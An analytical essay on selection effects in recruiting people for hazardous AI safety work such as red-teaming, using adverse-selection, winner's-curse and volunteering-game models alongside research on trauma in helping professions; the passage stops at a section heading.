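# Selection effects when recruiting volunteers for hazardous AI safety work

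## What is hazardous AI safety work, and who would be unsuited to it?

Hazardous AI safety work aims to make artificial intelligence systems safer but exposes the people doing it to psychological, legal, career or physical harm. Its best-known form is red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to make an AI system produce harmful output, so that the developer can fix the weakness before anyone exploits it. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, trace the term to United States military war games, in which some troops played the enemy and red stood for the Soviet Union. The practice spread to computer security and from there to AI companies. Hazardous safety work also includes reading users' distressing conversations with chatbots and, for outside researchers, probing a company's product without its permission.

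Most of these people are volunteers in the broad sense that they came forward by choice, whether or not anyone pays them. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and found incentives ranging from fixed payment and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety. Such appeals are mission appeals, which stress the good the work does for others. A career appeal stresses skills, advancement, status or pay, but it need not offer money. Gillespie and colleagues note that AI companies reward some outside experts with job opportunities, free use of the model or bragging rights instead.

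Suppose a red team advertises for people to spend a month drawing violent and abusive output from a chatbot, and the recruiter stresses how many people the work will protect. One applicant survived abuse, has never had treatment for the trauma, and applies because the cause matters to her. She may turn out to be the most perceptive tester on the team, but the work may also do her lasting damage. Appeals to the mission could attract people like her in particular, because those with the strongest reasons to care about preventing abuse may often be those whom a month of reading about it would hurt. But it is just as simple to suppose that survivors know what such material does to them and leave the job to people it troubles less.

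There is little direct evidence on which explanation fits AI safety recruits. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) listed the selection of red-teamers among the field's open questions in their research workshop proposal, *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, and noted that non-disclosure agreements often hide the practice from outsiders.

### The hazards

The most obvious hazard is distressing content. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had worked as red-teamers, wrote in the *Boston Globe* that one image, of a dead face hanging by its hair from someone's fist, would stay with them "for way too long". *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff et al., 2025) opens its discussion of red-teamers' mental health with that passage. Workers who never attack a system also see such material. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read and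 rate real conversations with ChatGPT. Cox was concerned about the users' privacy, but people who treat a chatbot as a therapist also write things that are hard to read. Another, much smaller OpenAI group looks for disturbing messages among millions and cannot keep up, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

Automation has not ended this exposure. Of the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 190 used automated attackers. In their own experiment, AI agents carried out all 22,500 attacks, but the researchers still read accounts of murder and abuse in the results. Some of the strain comes from sources other than particular texts. In September 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that several staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models from outside the companies that make them, had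 taken leave over mental health difficulties. The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"), relayed the story and linked the strain to studying AI's dangers directly.

Acting as a malicious person differs from reading about one. Gillespie and colleagues describe how the tester takes on the persona of, say, a harasser or a trafficker, works out how that person would misuse the system, and then judges how harmful the answer is. One red-teamer offered the motto, "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." The specific danger of this role-play is moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow when people do, or fail to prevent, something that violates their deepest moral beliefs.

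Pendse and colleagues support the distinction between doing and seeing with studies of American veterans. Those who had killed in war showed more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder than those who had not, even after researchers accounted for how much violence each had experienced. Red-teamers kill nobody and know that they are talking to a program, so Pendse and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mel Slater's group, which rebuilt Stanley Milgram's obedience study in virtual reality. Participants who were asked to give electric shocks to a virtual learner had physical stress reactions even though they knew she was not real, and even when she communicated only by text. But the text version, which is the closest to chatting with a model, produced the weaker reaction, and stress during a laboratory session is very different from lasting illness.

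People who test models for biological and chemical risks handle dangerous knowledge. To judge whether a model has given real help with a poison or a pathogen, they have to know what real help would look like, and they still know it after the contract ends. In the experiment by Feffer and colleagues, the most specific physical harm was the production of a toxin, and the researchers did not release the raw outputs publicly. A leak would harm other people first, but the tester has to keep the information secret and might take some of the blame if it got out.

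Testers face the greatest legal risk when a test might produce child sexual abuse material. Britain's laws on criminal liability prevented developers from testing for it, according to CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025), and the government proposed an amendment to let "authorised testers" do so. In Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn describes red-teamers in the United States as working "with one hand tied behind their backs". Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its possession law, but testers there are still subject to stricter federal law. Careful testers use lawful substitutes for the forbidden content, but a test can still produce illegal material unintentionally, as the industry alliance Tech Coalition warns in *How red teaming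 can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks American states to enact a safe harbor, meaning legal protection for people who try in good faith to prevent such material. Independent testers may lack the legal support that employees can get from their employer's lawyers.

People who do AI safety work can lose jobs, income or access to the models they study. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes how outside researchers who test a model without waiting for approval can break company policy and lose their accounts. Those who study the model for a living cannot easily work without that access. Red-teamers on short contracts with non-disclosure agreements take a financial risk if they speak openly about how the job affects them. Other people deliberately give up their jobs. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026)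 reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over concerns that AI could cause human extinction.

### Five ways to be unsuited

A recruiter who calls an applicant unsuited might mean any of five things: that she is more likely than other people to be harmed by the work, that the harm would be more severe for her, that she does not know the risk, that she could not leave, or that she would endanger others. Any one of these can be true without the rest.

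A person's vulnerability is the expected harm to her from a particular role, whether or not she knows it. It depends on both the likelihood and the severity of harm. For example, a tester with a 40% chance of two bad weeks is eight times as likely to be harmed as a tester with a 5% chance of a year's illness, but her expected harm is only about six days, compared with about eighteen for the other tester.

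Vulnerability therefore depends on both the person and the role. The abuse survivor might be at high risk during a month of abusive role-play but at no special risk when testing a model's chemistry. Zhang and colleagues similarly list resilience among the skills that vary between red-teamers and affect how they cope. However, the history that makes an applicant vulnerable may also make her useful. Pendse and colleagues argue that effective testing draws on testers' own lives, and they cite a participant in a 2023 event who got more interesting results by using personal experience to attack the system. Gillespie and colleagues mention testers who pose as a user with a history of eating disorders seeking dieting advice. Someone who has had an eating disorder would probably do that well, but she might be the wrong person to ask because of that history.

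Applicants can be unaware of what the job involves or of how they will react to it. Conflict photographers prepare for disturbing material by asking colleagues what it is like to look at, and Pendse and colleagues recommend that red-teamers do the same. This works less well when colleagues have signed agreements not to discuss their work, or when the recruits are beginners. More than 2,000 volunteers took part in the red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, where the organisers had lowered the technical barriers so that novices, even children, could join. A person can also know exactly what the material contains but misjudge her own reaction to it. If she understands both and still applies, a recruiter may not be entitled to overrule her choice.

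Whether a person can leave depends heavily on her outside option, the best alternative she has to taking the role. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported on outsourced workers whose job was to make ChatGPT less toxic. For someone with few other sources of income, even that wage could be a reason to stay. Good jobs can also be hard to leave, and Gillespie and colleagues point out that salaried staff may be unable to refuse when their employer asks them to red-team. A volunteer who believes that other people will suffer if she stops could also find it hard to leave. A resilient worker who cannot leave may end up worse off than a vulnerable one who quits early.

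Applicants who are dangerous to others pose a separate problem, since they may be in no danger themselves. They might want the toxin data for their own use or be careless with it. Some people might become dangerous in the role. Pendse and colleagues cite reports of content moderators who adopted the fringe views they repeatedly saw. In a *New York Times* article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, Pfefferkorn complains that current laws fail to distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users. Recruiters reading application forms have much the same difficulty telling the two apart.

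The survivor who answered the advertisement is probably vulnerable, but she may also understand the risk better than any other applicant, be free to leave at any time, and pose no danger to others. These distinctions matter in practice because the remedies differ. Better information helps an applicant who does not know the risk, but not one who knows it and needs the money.

### Selection effects and exposure effects

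Suppose a survey finds that 30% of red-teamers are distressed, compared with 15% of the public (these figures are invented). A reader could naturally conclude that the work harms people or, if they already suspected the recruiters, that the recruiters hire troubled people.

A selection effect is a way in which the people in a role already differed from the wider population before they took it. An exposure effect is a change that the work causes in them. Either effect, or a mixture of the two, could produce the survey result. Each row below describes 100 recruits whose history would lead to the same 30%.

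| What happened | Distressed on entry | Further cases caused by the work | Distressed at the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits resembled the public, and the work harmed some | 15 | 15 | 30 of 100 |
| Recruits arrived distressed, and the work changed nothing | 30 | 0 | 30 of 100 |
| Recruits were unusually steady, and the work harmed many | 5 | 25 | 30 of 100 |
| Recruits resembled the public, the work harmed many, and 20 of the distressed quit | 15 | 29 | 24 of 80 |

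Simply comparing red-teamers with the public can badly understate the harm when recruits are unusually steady. In that group, the gap is 15 points, but the work caused 25 cases, because selecting steady people hid part of the damage. Damage is also hidden when distressed workers quit before the survey. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would have to measure people before they start, follow them after they leave, and compare them with similar people who never took the job.

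Even a clear selection effect on distress would not settle whether recruiting attracts the wrong people, because a person's distress on arrival does not establish how vulnerable they are to harm from the work. Someone unhappy may be unaffected by violent text, while someone cheerful may be easily hurt by it. If recruits arrived more distressed than the public and the work did not change their distress, the role did them no harm.

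### Adverse and advantageous selection

Economists use the term "adverse selection" for selection that works against the party doing the choosing. Their standard example is the used-car market in George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*. Sellers know how good their cars are but buyers do not, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and a buyer values any car at one and a half times what its owner does. Both buyer and seller could then gain from the sale of any car worth more than $0.

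At a price of $1,000, however, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers refuse to pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better cars withdraw, and the average value of the remaining cars falls to $375 for owners and about $560 for buyers. At any price *p* up to $2,000, the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which is less than *p*. The market therefore collapses even though nobody has behaved irrationally.

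Akerlof saw the same mechanism in medical insurance for people over 65. As the insurer raises the premium, healthy people drop out, and a growing share of the remaining customers expect to need treatment. Insurance can also attract lower-risk people. Cautious drivers may be both keener to buy cover and less likely to crash than reckless ones, in which case insured drivers have fewer accidents than uninsured ones.

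Selection for hazardous work is adverse when recruits are on average more vulnerable than the population they come from, and advantageous when they are less vulnerable. The classification therefore depends on which population is used for comparison. Recruits to a red team could be more vulnerable than other software engineers but less vulnerable than the public, so a critic and a defender of the recruiter could each cite a true comparison.

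Recruiting for hazardous work differs from selling used cars in who bears the loss. The buyer of a bad car bears the loss, so its owner has good reason to sell. A vulnerable applicant bears the harm herself, which gives her a reason to decline. Suppose a role pays $3,000 more than the next best job, and the harm would be equivalent to losing $1,000 for one applicant and $5,000 for another. If both know their own figures, the less vulnerable applicant accepts and the other declines. Selection is then advantageous even though the recruiter has learned nothing about either of them. If neither knows and both guess $2,000, both accept. That safeguard is then lost, but the recruits are on average only as vulnerable as the population they came from. For selection to become adverse, something has to attract vulnerable people more strongly than others, such as a closer attachment to the cause or worse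 alternatives elsewhere.

The applicant does not always bear the loss alone. An employer pays for sick leave and gets poorer testing from a distressed team, so it has its own reasons to care about vulnerability. With applicants who are dangerous to others, the recruiter is again in the position of Akerlof's buyer. A person who wants access to toxin data knows her own intentions and gains by concealing them, while someone else suffers the damage. If the recruiter cuts the pay, honest testers with good alternatives go elsewhere, but the person who wants the data still applies.

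## When does volunteering attract the people most likely to be harmed?

The main safeguard against adverse selection is that vulnerable applicants have a reason to decline, because they would bear the harm themselves. A simple model shows when this safeguard would fail.

Give each potential recruit three numbers. The benefit *b* is everything the role offers her apart from the harm: pay, career prospects and the satisfaction of serving the mission, less the value of her outside option. The true harm *c* is her vulnerability. The error *e* is the amount by which she overestimates that harm, so it is negative if she underestimates it. She applies if

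*b* > *c* + *e*

All three are in the same unit, such as thousands of dollars. Suppose true harm follows a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, so about two-thirds of people would suffer harm between 6 and 14. Errors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, and are unrelated to true harm. People therefore judge their own risk correctly on average, though individuals can be far off. For now, the benefit is 8 for everyone.

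### Volunteers underestimate their own risk

Perceived harm, *c* + *e*, has a mean of 10 and a variance of 16 + 9 = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. People apply if they perceive a harm below 8, and about 34% do. Applicants expect a harm of 4.7 on average, but their true mean harm is 6.6. They underestimate it by 1.9 on average, even though the mean error in the whole population is zero.

This happens because applicants tend to be both harder to hurt than average and more likely to underestimate the harm they would suffer. Their perceived harm is 5.3 below the population mean. In the model, this gap splits in proportion to the variances of actual harm and of error in perceiving it, so resilience accounts for 16/25 of the gap, or 3.4, and error for the other 1.9.

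Selection in this example is advantageous, since the applicants' true harm of 6.6 is well below the population's 10. But about 32% of the applicants face a harm greater than 8 and would have declined if they had known. A recruiter who later hears that the work was worse than people expected cannot conclude that the advertisement misled them, because an honest advertisement would produce the same complaint.

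Economists know a closely related result from auctions. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, describes oil companies bidding for the right to drill on the same piece of land. Each company's experts estimate how much the oil is worth, and their estimates are right on average. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is probably too high. In the harsher version of the curse, the winner pays more than the land is worth, while in the milder version it still makes a profit, but a smaller one than it expected.

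Volunteers can suffer either version, depending on how much the role offers:

| Benefit to everyone | Share who apply | Harm they expect | Harm they suffer | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 1.6 | 4.6 | −0.6 |
| 8 | 34% | 4.7 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 66% | 7.2 | 8.2 | 3.8 |

With a benefit of 8, the average recruit expects to gain 3.3 but gains only 1.4, which is the milder form of the curse. With a benefit of 4, she ends up worse off. Few people accept such a poor offer, and those who do underestimate the harm by 3.0 on average. Unpaid or badly paid hazardous work may therefore attract people who are resilient but badly mistaken about how much it will harm them.

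In an auction, the most optimistic bidder wins, so every additional bidder makes the winner's mistake larger. A volunteer compares the harm with her own benefit, so the number of other applicants makes no difference to her unless the recruiter picks whoever seems keenest. The auction logic also applies to altruists whose actions affect everyone. A harmful initiative goes ahead too often because it takes only one well-meaning person who overestimates its value, a problem Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

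An applicant could correct for her own optimism. Suppose she perceives a harm of 7 but knows that the average person would suffer 10 and that first impressions are unreliable. Her best estimate is 10 − (16/25) × 3, or about 8.1, so she should turn down a benefit of 8. If everyone reasoned this way, about 27% would apply, and their estimates of their own risk would be right on average.

However, experiments suggest that many people do not make such corrections. Thaler describes auctions that Max Bazerman and William Samuelson held among business students, in which each jar of coins or other objects was worth $8. The students' average estimate was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. In another experiment, 69 students played a company takeover game with the same arithmetic as Akerlof's used cars, in which any positive bid loses money on average. They played it 20 times and saw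 the result each time, but only five learned to bid a dollar or less. In another laboratory auction, construction managers did no better than students, although their firms bid for contracts all the time. The researchers thought the managers relied on rules of thumb from their trade that did not carry over to the laboratory. An experienced content moderator who moves to abusive role-play might likewise rely on rules of thumb that do not carry over.

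*Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory* (Ali, Mihm and colleagues, 2021) provides more encouraging evidence. Subjects played two-player games in which the other player's information could lead to adverse or advantageous selection, and they behaved very differently when neither player had that information. Many of them accounted for selection, and they responded more to the adverse kind. But these players had to allow for what somebody else knew, whereas a volunteer has to doubt her own first impression, and in a new kind of work she may not know what harm the average person suffers.

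### How fast must the benefit rise with vulnerability?

However large these mistakes are, applicants are less vulnerable on average than the population as long as the benefit is the same for everyone. As the table shows, tripling the pay would attract more vulnerable people than before, but applicants' average harm would only rise toward the population average of 10, not above it. Selection becomes adverse only when the role is worth more to vulnerable people than to others.

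To find out how much more, call a person's net attraction to the role *s* = *b* − *c* − *e*. She applies if *s* is positive. Applicants are more vulnerable than average if attraction and true harm rise together, meaning that their covariance is positive. Because errors are unrelated to true harm, this covariance is

Cov(*c*, *s*) = Cov(*b*, *c*) − Var(*c*)

Selection is therefore adverse when Cov(*b*, *c*) exceeds Var(*c*). If all the quantities follow normal distributions, the applicants' mean harm is

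mean of *c* + *M* × [Cov(*b*, *c*) − Var(*c*)] / SD(*s*)

where *M* is a positive number that depends only on the share of people who apply. Dividing the condition by Var(*c*) gives its plain meaning: the benefit must rise by more than one unit for each extra unit of harm. If one person would suffer 10 and another 14, the role must be worth over 4 more to the second person, on average, before vulnerable people become the likelier applicants.

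This condition is hard to meet. Suppose the benefit still has a mean of 8 but now varies between people with a standard deviation of 6. The third column below shows the applicants' mean harm when people perceive all of their own vulnerability, apart from random error. The population's mean harm is still 10.

| Correlation of benefit and harm | Extra benefit per unit of harm | Applicants' mean harm, full self-knowledge | Applicants' mean harm, half self-knowledge |
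|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 9.3 | 10.7 |
| 0.67 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 10.7 | 12.1 |

With full self-knowledge, a correlation of 0.5 between benefit and harm is still too weak for volunteering to attract the people most likely to be harmed, and few human traits correlate that strongly. The benefit must also vary more between people than the harm does. If the benefit's standard deviation were 3 instead of 6, selection would still be advantageous even with a perfect correlation.

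Insurance meets the condition much more easily than volunteering does. Siegelman (2004), in *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, gives the example of a man who knows he will die tomorrow and can buy life insurance at a price based on average risk. The higher a buyer's risk, the more a policy is worth to them, because it pays out when the harm occurs. Employers do not normally pay red-teamers more for being easily hurt, so if vulnerable people get more out of the role, it must be for some other reason.

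The last column of the table shows what happens if people recognise only a fraction *k* of what makes them different from the average. With *k* = 0.5, someone who would suffer a harm of 14 expects 12, before any random error, and someone who would suffer 6 expects 8. The safeguard is then half as strong, and the benefit needs to rise by only *k* units to offset each extra unit of harm. A correlation of 0.5, which was too weak before to raise applicants' mean harm above the population average of 10, now raises it to 10.7.

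Selection therefore depends on both how well people know their own vulnerability and how strongly the work attracts vulnerable people. If people knew nothing about their own vulnerability, selection would be adverse even if the work attracted vulnerable people only slightly more than others. People who have never read such material for a living probably know less about their vulnerability than experienced moderators do.

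In the model, a career appeal that everyone values equally raises everyone's *b* by the same amount, so it cannot make selection adverse. A mission appeal about protecting abuse victims might mean most to people who have been victims, which would raise the covariance directly. Career appeals could also raise it if people with few other prospects valued them most. A recruitment experiment with health workers in Zambia studied how real applicants respond to such appeals. The model leaves out tasks that need only one volunteer, where each person waits for someone with less to lose.

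### What could tie benefit to vulnerability?

The most straightforward candidate is a case where volunteers have poor alternatives, because the same misfortune can limit a person's options and make them easier to harm. For example, some young adults may enlist in the armed forces to escape abusive or neglectful homes, according to *Direct and indirect associations of childhood adversities with functional impairment*. Home is their alternative to enlisting, and it may also have done them lasting damage.

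The same paper notes that population studies consistently find more adverse childhood experiences among volunteer-era American military personnel than among civilians. These experiences include abuse, neglect and serious household problems before age 18, and researchers usually count them with a checklist. The size of the difference is less certain. *The Effects of Adverse Childhood Experiences and Warfare Exposure* cites one study in which 27.3% of volunteer-era veterans reported four or more, compared with about 15% of middle-class civilians. In a second study, 24.5% of female veterans reported four or more, but only 12.3% of male veterans did, which is below the civilian figure. Neither comparison shows why people enlisted.

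Childhood adversity seems to have made some military recruits more vulnerable. LeardMann, Smith and Ryan (2010), in *Do adverse childhood experiences increase the risk of postdeployment posttraumatic stress disorder*, followed 8,391 male US Marines who had answered a questionnaire at the recruit depot and were later deployed. Those who had reported more than one category of adversity were significantly more likely to be diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder afterwards. Because they answered before deployment, it could not have affected how they remembered their childhoods. But combat is a very different exposure from reading violent text.

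Outsourced AI workers like those in Kenya had poor alternatives, but that does not show that they were more easily hurt than their neighbours. Specialists whom AI companies recruit can often find other good jobs, so this link is probably weaker for them.

The abuse survivor, by contrast, applied to the red team because she wanted her suffering to serve some purpose. Psychologists have long discussed "wounded healers", people whose own injuries lead them to care for others. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Career Choice of Helping Professionals*, by Bryce, Pye and colleagues, examined 28 studies of childhood trauma and the choice of careers such as psychology, nursing and social work. In 12 of the studies, participants had chosen the work partly to find meaning in what had happened to them or to help themselves heal. Eight studies referred to a desire to rescue others from the same experience.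 The reviewers interpret this using a theory of career choice in which people try to "actively master what they passively suffer".

Surveys also find a lot of trauma in these professions. *National Survey of Psychologists' Sexual and Physical Abuse History* found that about 70% of the women and 33% of the men had experienced physical or sexual abuse, although only 58% of those approached replied. *Workplace trauma and professional quality of Life in clinical and forensic psychiatry* cites a review by Mercer and colleagues, which found that 25% to 31% of mental health professionals reported four or more adverse childhood experiences, compared with 12.5% of people in the original 1998 study of such experiences. If these figures are comparable, a person with four or more of these experiences is 2.3 to 3.1 times as likely to enter the profession as someone with fewer.

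Studies comparing occupations have also found more early adversity among people in or training for the helping professions. Bryce and colleagues cite one that found more childhood trauma among 340 female psychotherapists than among 2,623 women in other work, and another that found psychologists had taken on a parent's role as children more often than physicists had. According to *Troubled times*, social work students reported more family trauma before the age of 21 than business students did.

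Childhood trauma comes before the job, so the job cannot have caused it, but the work could affect how readily people report it. *You can't swim well if there is a weight dragging you down* points out that nurses may be more willing than others to recognise and disclose abuse because they see it in their patients. Part of the apparent selection effect would then be an effect of the job on reporting. In one study that Bryce and colleagues reviewed, a difference between the sexes could also be mistaken for a difference between occupations, because most of the social workers were women and most of the business professionals were men. Many of the reviewed studies also used convenience samples.

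Another weakness of asking therapists why they chose their work is that it leaves out survivors who did not become therapists. Bryce and colleagues studied 121 survivors of sexual violence and reported that altruism had led about 12% of them to choose a helping profession. A motive that is common among survivors in the profession may therefore lead only a minority of all survivors to enter it.

The evidence closest to the red-teaming case concerns therapists who treat sex offenders. They also deal with the perpetrator's side of abuse, and some researchers have proposed that people who were abused as children choose this specialism in particular. *Therapists’ Experiences in Their Work With Sex Offenders and People With Pedophilia* cites a survey in which 75% of 252 such therapists said they had experienced some form of child abuse. But no study had compared therapists across specialisms. The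 high figure could therefore mean that people who were abused are drawn to this specialism, that they are drawn to therapy in general, or that they were more likely to answer the survey.

This is adverse selection only if a history of trauma also predicts greater harm in the role. *Personal trauma history and secondary traumatic stress in mental health professionals* reviews research on secondary traumatic stress, the trauma symptoms that people can develop from contact with other people's trauma. Three-quarters of the studies found significant levels of it among mental health professionals, who also reported more trauma of their own than the general population did in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom. But the professionals with secondary traumatic stress may not be the ones with a history of trauma. The review of sex offender therapists cites a study with more direct evidence,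 in which therapists with a history of abuse showed more disruptions on a psychological test than those without one. A smaller study of doctoral nursing students, cited in *Workplace trauma and professional quality of Life in clinical and forensic psychiatry*, linked childhood adversity to a poorer professional quality of life. These associations alone do not show that the work hurt such people more, since they may have been worse off before they started. Some professionals believe that their childhoods made them more resilient with distressed clients. They may be right about themselves, but people overwhelmed by the work are more likely to have left before researchers could study them.

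These studies provide fair support for the idea that trauma survivors choose helping careers partly because they want purpose. They provide weaker support for the idea that those careers attract the people the work will hurt most. None of them covered red-teamers.

Guilt could tie benefit to vulnerability in a similar way, but this is conjecture. An engineer who helped to build a system that she now considers dangerous might feel that she should make up for it by doing unpleasant work. Testing the system would relieve her guilt, and that relief is part of *b*. If she is also prone to blaming herself, playing a trafficker all day might put her at greater risk of moral injury. Guilt is not among the eleven themes that Bryce and colleagues drew from their 28 studies, so the research on helping professions offers little evidence on this point.

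Anxiety about AI is another conjectural link between volunteering and harm, and it is specific to this field. Someone who lies awake worrying about an AI catastrophe may gain more than others from a job that lets her do something about it, but she may also find it harder to spend her days studying how a catastrophe could happen. But useful work and well-informed colleagues might instead calm her, in which case she would benefit a lot and be harmed little. The reports of staff taking leave from the UK's AI Security Institute fit the first account, but they do not establish how anxious those people were when they joined.

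### When payment draws in people who find it hard to learn the risk

In the model so far, people's errors are random. In reality, an applicant can ask former testers about the work, read samples of the material or think about how she has reacted in the past. Learning in these ways takes more time and effort for some people than for others. Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2025), in *Who Opts In?*, show that payment can then disproportionately draw in the people for whom learning is harder.

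They consider a person who can take part in something in return for a payment *m*. The outcome is good with probability *μ* and bad otherwise. Before the payment, taking part is worth *π*<sub>G</sub> in the good case and *π*<sub>B</sub> in the bad one. She chooses how much to find out and then decides, which amounts to choosing her probabilities of taking part in each case, *p*<sub>G</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>. She picks them to maximise

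*μp*<sub>G</sub>(*π*<sub>G</sub> + *m*) + (1 − *μ*)*p*<sub>B</sub>(*π*<sub>B</sub> + *m*) − *λI*

Here *I* is the amount of information she acquires, measured by the reduction in her uncertainty, and *λ* is her cost per unit. With a higher payment, she loses less by wrongly agreeing and more by wrongly refusing, so she needs less reassurance before she agrees.

Suppose the good outcome brings no loss, the bad one brings a loss of 1, and the two are equally likely. Someone who can get information easily (*λ* = 0.1) nearly always finds out which outcome she faces and acts accordingly, so raising the payment from 0.4 to 0.6 increases her chance of taking part only from 49% to 51%. Someone who finds information harder to get (*λ* = 0.3) stays less certain, so the same increase in payment affects her more, and her chance rises from 40% to 60%. If the population contains equal numbers of both types,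 the second type grows from 45% to 54% of participants. The share of second-type participants who meet the bad outcome also rises, from 10% to 24%.

Ambuehl and colleagues tested the theory on 584 students in Cologne. In each round, students could accept a gamble that paid €2, €6 or €10 and then, with equal probability, cost them either nothing or €12. At the lowest payment, they would either gain €2 or lose €10. Before deciding, they could study a list of solved sums, some of them wrong. Most of the answers were correct if the gamble would cost nothing, and most were wrong if it would cost €12. Students could check as many answers as they liked, with no time limit.

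The researchers made learning harder by lengthening the list and bringing the numbers of right and wrong answers closer together. Raising the payment from €2 to €10 increased participation from 40% to just under 55% when the list had 25 sums, and from 15% to over 60% when it had 100.

The students also differed in how much they disliked checking sums, which the researchers measured by asking how much money they would want for doing it. When the lists had 100 sums, the half of students who disliked the task more made up 37% of those who accepted the gamble at €2 and 53% at €10. Higher payments also reduced the share of participants who had taken advanced mathematics at school, but not the share who had taken advanced German.

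Ambuehl and colleagues tested whether these students were simply more tempted by money or less afraid of losing it. They ran a control treatment that blurred most of the list and told students how many of the visible answers were right. Students could no longer choose how much to learn, but their taste for risk was unchanged. The change in who took part disappeared, which is good evidence that the choice of how much to learn had caused it.

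The result applies to more than pay. Ambuehl and colleagues point out that raising the payment is equivalent to worsening the safe outside option. A person who has just lost her job might therefore look less closely at the risks of the next one, especially if she found those risks hard to investigate. Non-disclosure agreements make it harder for every applicant to learn about the risks, and according to the theory, differences between people then matter more. The students in the experiment recognised that they made worse choices with longer lists, but they underestimated how much worse.

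Even so, the experiment did not produce adverse selection as defined here. Half of the gambles were losing ones, but even with the longest lists, students who accepted a gamble won between 60% and 80% of the time, depending on the payment. Higher pay weakened their self-protection without reversing it, just as a uniform increase in *b* does in the participation model. This mechanism would produce adverse selection only if the people who find learning hard were also more vulnerable to begin with. That is possible, for instance among novices who do not know whom to ask and have never practised coping with such material, but the experiment did not test it.

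Findings from a laboratory gamble may not apply to appeals to a mission. The theory requires an incentive that, like cash, makes taking part more valuable whatever the outcome. The satisfaction of protecting others may depend on the outcome, because a tester who breaks down in the first week protects few people. Readers can also infer from an advertisement about saving children from abuse that the work involves reading about abuse, whereas Ambuehl and colleagues told students the odds so that they could infer nothing from the payment.

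The students could also have found the right answer by checking enough sums, whereas an applicant cannot look up how a month of violent role-play will affect her. The model allows for some risk that nobody can resolve, but differences in learning matter only if applicants can learn something. If confidentiality agreements and inexperience mean that applicants can find out almost nothing, they are closer to the students in the control treatment, where higher pay did not favour those who disliked checking. The mechanism is therefore most plausible for hazards that a diligent applicant could investigate and a hurried one would not, such as the legal risks of a test or the terms for leaving a contract.

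## When does volunteering attract the people best able to bear the risk?

Many hazardous tasks need only one person. Suppose someone on a safety team of ten must read a batch of violent chat transcripts before the company can release a model. Everyone wants the transcripts read but would prefer that someone else read them. In the participation model, each applicant considered only her own benefit and harm, but here she also has a reason to wait for a colleague who would suffer less to volunteer.

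### The waiting game

Bliss and Nalebuff (1984) modelled this kind of waiting in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*. Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994) summarise the model's assumptions in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*. Everyone gets the same value from the finished task, but the burden of doing it differs between people, and each person knows only her own. One volunteer is enough, and delay is bad for everyone. The game then has an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that nobody can improve on by changing only her own, in which people with larger burdens wait longer. The person with the smallest burden therefore volunteers first, without a recruiter having to measure anyone's burden.

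A two-person example shows why. Let the finished task be worth *b* to each person, let *c* be a person's own cost, and let the value of the task shrink at a rate *r* as time passes. Waiting a moment longer costs her *r*(*b* − *c*), because it postpones her net gain, but it saves her *c* if the other person steps forward in that moment. Someone with a high cost loses less by waiting and could save more, so she holds out longer. If costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *b*, the time she waits is

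*T*(*c*) = (1/*r*) × [*c*/(*b* − *c*) + ln(1 − *c*/*b*)]

If the benefit starts at 100 and shrinks by about 5% a week, a person who would lose 20 by volunteering waits about four days before volunteering. A person who would lose 40 waits three weeks, and one who would lose 60 waits almost twelve weeks.

Bilodeau and Slivinski object that such games have many other equilibria. If everybody expects a particular person to do the job, she gains nothing by holding out and the others gain nothing by stepping forward, even if her cost is the highest. To get a single equilibrium, they assume that people know one another's costs and benefits and that time is limited. Each person then has a last moment when doing the job is still worth it to them. The person whose last moment comes latest knows that nobody else will do the job once the others' last moments have passed, so she may as well act at once.

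Other things being equal, the person who volunteers is the one with the highest ratio of benefit to harm, who may not be the one who would suffer least. Suppose the abuse survivor values the reading at 300 and would suffer 100, while a colleague values it at 100 and would suffer 40. The survivor's ratio is 3 and the colleague's is 2.5, so the survivor volunteers although she would suffer far more. Bliss and Nalebuff's optimistic result therefore depends on equal benefits as well as self-knowledge. When benefits differ, it again matters how closely they rise with harm.

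### The volunteer's dilemma

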